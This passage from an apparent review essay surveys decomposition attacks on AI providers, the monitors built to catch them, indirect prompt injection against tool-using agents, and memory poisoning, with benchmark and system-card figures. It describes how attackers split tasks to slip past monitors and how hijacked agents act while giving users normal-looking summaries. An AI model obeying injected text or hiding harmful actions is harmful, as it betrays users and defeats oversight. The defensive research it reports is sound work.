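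If a weak model without safety training could do these tasks, an attacker would have no reason to split them up for a stronger one. To check this, Kothamasu and colleagues ran a control using a small Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but completed none of them either, so the tasks need a more capable agent, and an attacker gains something by getting past that agent's refusals. But because the control attempted only whole tasks, it doesn't show whether the small model could have completed the separate steps, which an attacker could run on their own computer without any provider watching.

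Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless when given them one at a time. If a guard's judgements were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 17% of six-step attacks. A better filter for single requests might not flag many more of them, because the steps were meant to be harmless in isolation.

DecompBench splits the task and clears the history at the same time. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated the two effects by giving nine models the steps of two harmful projects in three ways. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of what the project required. The models succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the steps came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh agent. Clearing the history therefore raised the success rate more than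 sending the steps separately did. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully more vulnerable to split tasks.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

When all the steps arrive in one conversation, a monitor can reread the conversation after each new request and judge whether the requests so far serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed this kind of sequential monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). They also built DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks split into human-checked steps. Mixing random harmless requests in among the steps made the attacks harder to recognise.

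DecomposedHarm gives a monitor credit for any flag at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether monitors flag an attack at the right moment. They turned the same tasks into full agent runs and marked a "harm window" in each harmful one:

$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}]$$

$E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag, $t^*$, falls inside $W$.

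In the phishing run mentioned earlier, the agent drafts the email at message 14. The window for a useful flag opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when the stolen data goes to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

The table shows how well several monitors detected decomposition attacks when they could flag at most 10% of harmless runs. An AUC of 1 means that a monitor rated every harmful run as more suspicious than every harmless one.

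| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, by its action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, by its content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, by the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that another model extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
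| User messages and tool results (Chen and colleagues) | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |

The figures in the last column somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the test results. Setting thresholds in advance lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

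A monitor with an AUC of 0.95 may still flag no more than half of attacks inside the window, because AUC ignores timing. A run counts as correctly ranked whether the suspicious score comes at message 5 or message 50. Nearly all the missing credit came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one case where nothing harmful had appeared yet. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

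An early flag still prevents the harm if the system stops the agent automatically, so half of the attacks did not necessarily get through. The 10% limit already accounts for false alarms on harmless runs. Early flags are more of a problem when a person has to confirm them, because a reviewer who opens the case at message 10 may find only ordinary preparation and let the agent continue. An operator could instead use an early flag to start closer monitoring, and wait for a harmful action before blocking the account.

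Timing was much better on prompt injection attacks. The monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's actions placed its first flag inside the window in 94.9% of these attacks, even though the typical window was only two messages long. Injected tasks usually have no long preparation that could trigger an early flag. Monitors that judged content raised many false alarms on the injection runs. The false-positive rate never fell below 63% for the one in the second row of the table, or below 86% for the basic version of Chen and colleagues' monitor.

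### Requests that the agent refuses

An agent sometimes notices an attack by itself and refuses to continue. To test how monitors respond, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 "refusal twins", copies of harmful runs that are identical until the agent refuses. In some, the agent refuses at $E$, so it never commits to anything harmful.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions could usually tell these twins from the harmful originals, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91. But with most language models in the monitor role, they flagged 28% to 48% of the twins, far above the 10% limit for harmless runs. With nearly every model, the content-based monitor gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because of the harm the agent described rather than what the agent did.

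Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. This makes sense for a monitor meant to stop agents, since the agent has already stopped. For a monitor that watches accounts, a refused request may be useful evidence, because somebody who is refused help with theft may split the task into smaller requests and try again. But an honest security tester also gets refused, so an operator should record refusals separately from completed harmful actions.

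### Connecting one account's sessions

A sequential monitor loses track of an attack when the user starts a new chat. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead tracked each user across chats. Their system scores each request, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious ones from the account's history, and has a language model judge them together. A simpler version that kept only the latest requests failed once an attacker had sent enough harmless ones to push out the harmful ones.

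With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for accounts. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless requests could still drive up the false-positive rate. The system's choice of requests also depends on how suspicious each one looks by itself, so it can discard a necessary step because that step looks ordinary.

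Magnet, the system that Isak and Dressman built, avoids this problem by recording what an account has obtained. Experts first list the components of each attack they want to detect. After session $j$, a language model reads the agent's output and produces a list $v_j$ with a 1 for each component the session provided and a 0 for every other. The account's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n$$

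where $\lor$ means that a component counts as present if any session provided it. A component stays in the inventory however many harmless sessions follow. The system flags the account once it holds a set fraction of the components of any one attack.

In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when each session was judged separately. A rival system that gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet's inventory added a little more.

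The inventory can recognise only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and it may flag honest people whose jobs involve every component of an attack. Anyone in procurement might carry out all four steps of the earlier supplier fraud in an ordinary week. Isak and Dressman's test would not have shown this problem clearly, because its harmless cases were ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks.

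In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the list of attacks with a search of past requests. For each new request, their system looks for earlier ones that seem to serve the same purpose, and a guard model judges them together. Ordinary search software does this poorly because it looks for similar topics. Questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale websites cover different topics, but all three could help somebody sell fake concert tickets. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to match requests by purpose.

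With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the guard, the system recognised 49.5% of harmful requests when given one related request and 76.5% when given five. Related requests were harder to find in a bank of 50,000 real user queries. After the researchers added misleading lookalikes, the top search result belonged to the same project as the request for 77% of requests overall and for 51% to 62% of harmful ones, depending on the search model.

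This approach needs a searchable archive of users' requests, so it has all the privacy problems of the retention policies described earlier. Liao and colleagues also warn that the system may retrieve unrelated requests from honest users and combine them into what looks like a harmful plan. They present the system as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### Steps that come from different accounts

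None of the three account and session studies tested attackers who changed accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this case. It works in three stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from all users.
3. When a request looks suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to block the new one.

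About 99% of requests have no noticeable delay, because the last stage rarely runs. The researchers tested the monitor by hiding attacks on cybersecurity tasks among real records of coding agents and web chats. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor detected 65.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate detected 55%. To detect 85% of attacks, the new monitor had to block 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary one about 9%.

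Despite the improvement, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 false alarms per million harmless conversations, and the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The 2026 paper concludes that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. However, the monitor unexpectedly helped catch ordinary attempts to get past a model's refusals, because attackers reused variations of the same text in different accounts.

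In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what the best possible monitor could do if attackers leave no such trace. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of an attack. They may belong to one criminal who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the provider sees identical requests in both cases, a monitor that relies on those requests has to treat the cases alike, so it cannot stop the criminal without sometimes blocking the strangers.

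The paper turns this into an exact trade-off. To stop an attack, a provider has to block at least one necessary component, and the cheapest choice is the one that the fewest honest users want. Let $D$ be the number of honest requests for the cheapest component of each attack, added up over all attacks, and let $B$ be the number of honest requests the provider is willing to block on average. If attackers get one attempt and honest users are otherwise indistinguishable from them, the lowest attack success rate the provider can achieve is

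$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that together need 365 components. In the simplest case, one honest user wants each component, so $D = 91$. To stop every attack, the provider has to block 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%. If it blocks only 1% of them, 96% of attacks succeed.

The provider does much better if honest users have established accounts. In the most favourable arrangement, it could stop every first attempt by blocking requests from unfamiliar accounts, though this would also block 0.8% of honest requests for the same components. But attackers can try again after a refusal, and their success rate in that arrangement rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers learn what the provider blocks when it refuses them, while the provider can't tell from a refusal whether it has stopped a criminal or an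 honest user.

Practical monitors did worse than the theoretical best. The researchers allowed them to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same components and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main test set, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded against the best monitor within both limits. Another monitor, given the exact component each request provided, could stop every attack only by blocking 22% of honest requests for the same components. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any honest user. The most important information the practical monitors lacked was who was working with whom, and a better understanding of each request would not supply it.

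These results look much worse than those of the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor, and it blocked nothing within the two limits. The results probably differ because Brown and colleagues' attackers hid among people doing mostly other things, while Sun and colleagues' attackers hid among people asking for exactly the same components. Real traffic is likely to fall between the two and to vary by subject, since many programmers need a login form but few people need the rarer steps of a laboratory procedure. Nobody outside the providers has the data to say how often each situation occurs, and Sun and colleagues' tasks and honest requests were synthetic.

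### Steps that go to different providers

An attacker can also send each step to a different company. Isak and Dressman suggest that sending each part to the model worst at recognising it would probably make attacks more successful, though they did not test this. Each provider would then see only a few requests and could not connect them with the rest from its own account records. Jones and colleagues' results show that splitting the work this way need not put the attacker at much of a disadvantage, because the easy steps can go to a weak model.

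Providers could share information about suspicious users, but sharing every harmless-looking request would put much of the public's AI use into a common archive. Sharing the details of banned accounts is more practical. This helps against repeat offenders but not against a new attacker whose individual requests all look innocent.

Isak and Dressman distinguish harm that an attacker extracts from an AI system, such as instructions for a weapon, from harm that the attacker deposits in a system the defender controls, such as flawed code in a company's software. Somebody can inspect deposited harm as a whole because the results of the separate steps end up together in the company's own files, whereas only the attacker combines the pieces of extracted harm.

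### What this means for restriction, monitoring and instrumentation

Restriction works best on deposited harm. About a quarter of the tasks in DecompBench involve tampering with audit records. An agent without permission to change those records would fail at that step, however innocent the request looked and however many accounts the attacker used. Against extracted harm, restriction burdens honest users much more, because they too lose any common component that a provider withholds from everyone. A better option is to require verification for the components that few honest people want, as Anthropic does for some security work.

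Monitoring can work, but only if the monitor sees enough of the activity. Monitors that follow a conversation or an account catch many more attacks than filters that read one request at a time, which have little evidence to judge by. Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign in 2025 by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. This is a reason to keep histories for some time, even though doing so reduces privacy, but it doesn't show that a provider can catch attackers who use many unconnected accounts.

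Sun and colleagues' results most strongly support better instrumentation, because their monitors lacked reliable links between accounts. Verified identities, payment details and limits on new accounts could help link accounts or make new identities harder to create. These measures would also exclude some honest people who can't or won't identify themselves, and a thief using a stolen account would appear to be its owner.

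Within a company's own systems, a monitor could also connect the steps by grouping events by supplier instead of by employee, since all four requests in the supplier fraud concern the same supplier. The grouped events would include the whole sequence even if the employee had borrowed colleagues' accounts, but the monitor would still need information about who owns the supplier.

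## Can an agent with tools be kept from obeying a stranger?

In prompt injection, the user is honest and the model only has to ignore a hostile instruction in the text it is reading, whereas a monitor facing a decomposition attack has to work out what the user is hiding. Developers have made models far better at ignoring such instructions since 2023, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to work.

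### One stream of text

Early researchers of prompt injection assumed that attackers typed their instructions into the chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger could attack through any text the model retrieved, and named this indirect prompt injection. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the web page the user had open. Instructions on the page changed the chatbot's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them.

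The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the web page as a single sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a program by an unknown author. They also noticed that attackers don't need to plan every detail, because a model given the goal may work out the steps.

Agents need to follow some instructions in outside text, so developers can't just train models to ignore them all. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of tool documentation, which has to influence an agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool. A coding agent installing a program also has to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. The model has to judge which of the stranger's instructions serve the user's request, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

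### Where strangers can write

A chatbot that obeyed instructions on a web page in 2023 could mislead its user, but an agent that does so can also send the user's files to someone else. Each tool that reads outside material gives strangers another place to put instructions, and they can achieve more as the agent gets more tools for taking action.

An attacker who puts an instruction on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit. Browser agents make a visit more likely. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, while agentic browsers let content shape their behaviour. With email, the attacker can choose the victim and send another message if the first one fails. An agent that both reads and sends email could pass the instruction on to other people's agents, like a computer worm.

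Hostile text can also arrive through a tool that works correctly. A shop's database returns genuine customer reviews and a code repository returns genuine comments, but anyone may have written them. Checking that the database is authentic therefore doesn't keep hostile text out.

Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions, a less obvious route that requires no hostile email or web page. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with the descriptions that MCP servers supply. The model reads the whole description, but the user may see only the tool's name or a short summary. In the demonstration, the description of a seemingly harmless tool contained instructions for the agent to read private files and include their contents in its call to the tool, which sent them to the attacker.

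Because all the tool descriptions share one prompt, a malicious one can change how the agent uses a trusted tool from another server, even if the user never calls the malicious tool. A server's operator can also change a description after the user has approved it.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings, each with its own tools, made-up data and two sets of tasks. User tasks are ordinary errands, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

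| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each pair, the hostile text sits somewhere the agent has to look to complete the user's task. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

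The best models in 2024 completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Less than 25% of attempted attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents, and 8% succeeded when a second system screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models that obeyed the attacker often failed to complete the attacker's task.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs in AgentDojo, but the benchmark's standard attacks are dated. None of those that Peters-Gill and colleagues used worked against an unprotected GPT-5.5. A good score may also be a poor guide to how a model handles other routes of attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through the four suites using two routes and found that comparisons between models did not hold up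 when the route changed.

### People as attackers

Public competitions test agents against people who adapt their attacks, rather than against a standard set of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one such competition, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which drew almost 2,000 participants. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

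The average success rate was 5.7% when participants attacked as the user and 27.1% when they attacked through third-party data. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. (These averages must use a different base from the 3.4%, so only the comparison between them is informative.) The models were much better at refusing a bad request from their user than at ignoring the same kind of request in something they read. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, an attacker allowed ten queries succeeded almost every time against most models.

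*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition devoted to attacks through outside data. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

The attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

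The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini in all of them. The rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply. Counting those, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

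A model's general ability did not predict its safety well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science exam, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Model family and training seemed to matter more.

Attacks also transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a weakness in a well-defended product can therefore often reuse it against other products.

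Participants had advantages that most criminals lack, since they could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who respond to the agent over several turns.

### One attempt and a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

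$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

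Measured attack success also rises with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt against Opus 4.5, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so the formula is a fair guide for a few attempts but too pessimistic for many. Even so, 63% is about thirteen times the single-attempt rate, and a company that looks only at the single-attempt rate will badly underestimate its risk.

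The success of an attack also depends on the kind of tool the agent uses. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%.

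### What the newest system cards report

In August 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted in Willison, 2025). By the following summer, he had reported progress in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Resistance has continued to improve since then, though the evidence comes mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their own models.

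OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections, and also rewarded the model for completing legitimate tasks. In the company's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The test uses the same family of automated attackers as the training, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance.

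In a second test, which used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but the second suggests that a persistent attacker would still succeed against Astra in about one scenario in twelve, which a reader who saw only the first test could miss.

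OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts' instructions 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

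Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The fourth column below applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios lost within ten attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Scenarios lost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 (16.4%) | 46% | 1 |
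| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 (9.1%) | 23% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 (6.4%) | 19% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 (1.8%) | 3% | 0 |

The safeguards combine probes that look for injections with a classifier that checks the agent's tool calls. They stopped nearly every attack, but Anthropic was replaying attacks that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had developed against the older Opus 4.7, not against these safeguards. An attacker who could study the safeguards might do better. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what customers face, zero losses in 110 scenarios would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 2.7%.

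Opus 5's results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. When the model launched, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September test, attacks on the same model without safeguards succeeded in seven scenarios. The earlier figure was for Anthropic's own software, so the safeguards may explain the difference.

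In 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, the model that obeyed the attacker was Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when Anthropic's misuse classifiers block a request. Opus 4.8 handled only about 11% of attempts, so attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of its sessions, compared with about 1% of sessions that stayed with Fable 5.1. The two groups of attacks probably differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. Still, a defence against misuse seems to have made hijacking easier, and a company that tested only its main model would have missed this.

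Anthropic's next model, Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

### Outside the laboratory

Researchers have found injection flaws in many products, including Bing Chat and the GitHub MCP server described earlier. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

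OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser in December 2025 after its own testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

A disclosed flaw is not proof that anyone was harmed, but one attack did reach users of Cline, a coding assistant. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version that installed a second agent on users' computers, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The attacker reportedly obtained the publishing credential through an injection flaw in an agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, which anyone could submit. The second agent was a legitimate program, so the attack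 did little damage compared with what the same access would have allowed.

Confirmed losses probably understate the problem, because an agent can still give the user a normal-looking reply after a successful injection. The victim may notice a missing payment months later and never connect it with the email that carried the injection.

Measuring how often strangers try to hijack agents would require a count of hostile instructions in ordinary emails, web pages and tool results. Flaws and losses don't show this rate, and neither do benchmarks and competitions, because every session in them contains an attack. Even a low rate can matter at scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one outside document in 10,000 contains an attack and that 0.5% of attacks succeed. An agent that reads 1,000 documents a day would be hijacked about once in five and a half years, but a company with 1,000 such agents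 would have a hijacking about every two days.

### What training and filters leave over

Training has made casual attacks much less likely to work, and filters reduce the chance further. An attacker who puts one hostile page on the web and hopes that a leading agent will read it will now probably fail. This protects most users most of the time without making the agent much less useful. Users of older or cheaper models are less protected, judging by the sessions that fell back to Opus 4.8.

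The remaining risk falls mostly on targets valuable enough to attack repeatedly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents adaptive attacks that defeated many published filters, and attackers can email a procurement agent as often as they like. Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. A 1% attack success rate is tolerable for a research assistant that reads public pages and writes a summary, but not for an agent that can change suppliers' bank details. The company should remove that ability or use a design such as CaMeL, which keeps outside text from adding steps to the agent's plan.

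Restrictions are easiest to apply when each tool has a clear function. A rule can block a call to "change bank details", but an agent that works through a graphical interface produces only clicks and keystrokes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that rules at that level are hard to write and break easily. Opus 4.6 was also most vulnerable when using graphical interfaces, so a company has good reason to give an agent a narrow tool for each job instead of control of a screen.

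Operators need independent logs because a hijacked agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In Gray Swan's competition, every successful attack on the email assistant ended with a harmless-looking summary. Checking a log, whether by a person or a program, would expose the discrepancy and show whether the agent had saved anything to its memory during the session.

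## How long does a planted memory last, and what removes it?

In experiments from 2026, planted memories still affected some agents more than 30 sessions after the attack. They usually weaken as other memories accumulate, but they are hard to remove completely because agents copy and summarise their own notes.

### Reading, storing, retrieving, acting

For memory poisoning to work, the agent has to read the hostile text, store it, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe storage and retrieval with two formulas. If $M_t$ is the agent's memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, then

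$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$U$ stands for whatever the memory system does when a session ends, such as extracting facts or merging new notes with old ones. When the user makes a new request $x_t$, the system recalls

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $\rho$ is the search that selects memories and $c_t$ is the text it adds to the prompt. The hostile document appears in $\tau_t$ only once. After that, only the memory carries the attack.

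A defence can act at several points. Screening new memories changes $U$, expiry and deletion change $M$, and filtering retrieval changes $\rho$. A check on the agent's actions applies after $c_t$ has reached the model. *The Price of Safety* (2026) similarly divides defences into write-time, read-time and act-time defences.

Suppose an agent retrieves a planted memory in 20% of sessions and obeys it in 30% of those. The attack then succeeds in 6% of sessions. Over 30 independent sessions, the chance of at least one success is

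$$1 - (1 - 0.2 \times 0.3)^{30} = 1 - 0.94^{30} \approx 84\%$$

Halving the retrieval rate lowers this only to 60%, because the attack has another chance to work in every session. A screen that keeps out 90% of planted memories lowers it to about 8%, because each memory is screened only once, when the agent saves it. This is a good reason to start by screening what agents save, although an attacker can always try again by sending another document.

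### What agents choose to save

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 700 pairs of a realistic document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was about things such as the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent acts. An automated search had refined the attack through repeated trials. The researchers then put false memories into each agent's store and tested separately whether a new session would retrieve them and whether the agent would obey them.

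| Model | Stored, preferences and beliefs | Stored, agent actions | Actions: retrieved for a related request | Actions: obeyed once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

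The models differed far more in what they stored than in what they did afterwards. Multiplying the last three columns gives a success rate of about 69% for GPT-5.5 and under 4% for Sonnet 4.6, and storage accounts for nearly all of that gap.

These rates are for a strong attack. With a simpler one from earlier research, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the false preferences and beliefs. It also stored fewer when the test presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does, so the rate depends on the scaffolding as well as the model. On the live websites, ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose those attacks from ones that had already worked, so this result shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would succeed.

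An agent may save hostile text even if nobody tells it to. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes into memory:

- The text itself tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent has standing instructions to save important information, and the text looks important.
- The agent summarises a long session and includes the text in the summary.
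- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's step.

The last route can get worse with use, because some agents revise their procedures each time they run them and treat any step that caused no error as proven.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, using the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in both. On average, OpenClaw stored the planted instruction 34% of the time and Hermes 67%. Of the stored instructions, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two stages for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes was much easier to poison because, to help with long jobs, it saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve memories.

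### From storage to action

A planted memory can stay hidden until somebody asks about a related subject. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, agents retrieved false memories for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A procurement agent with a false note about one supplier's bank details could therefore work normally for weeks, until an employee paid that supplier.

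The memory system also makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues chained ordinary AgentDojo tasks into sequences of separate sessions that shared one memory, with hostile text appearing once, in the first session. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and counted only what happened in later sessions.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed once retrieved | Runs with at least one later success |
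|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 14.5% |

Mem0 saves short facts extracted from a session, which probably explains why it lost the hostile instruction more often. Graphiti keeps the whole session, but its search returns brief statements about how things are related. In one inspected run, the store contained the instruction word for word, but the search did not return it.

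The runs also show that sessions are not independent. With Letta, the attack succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks, but all of these successes came from 16.7% of the runs. If each task had carried the same independent risk, about 65% of runs would have had at least one success. The 84% in the earlier illustration is therefore probably too high for a typical agent. However, an agent that has acted on a planted memory once may keep doing so.

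These attacks were not tailored to the memory system. Tailored versions succeeded more often on all five systems, and in 51% of runs with Letta. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) also reports high success rates for GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. Across five memory systems and four fairly small models, agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

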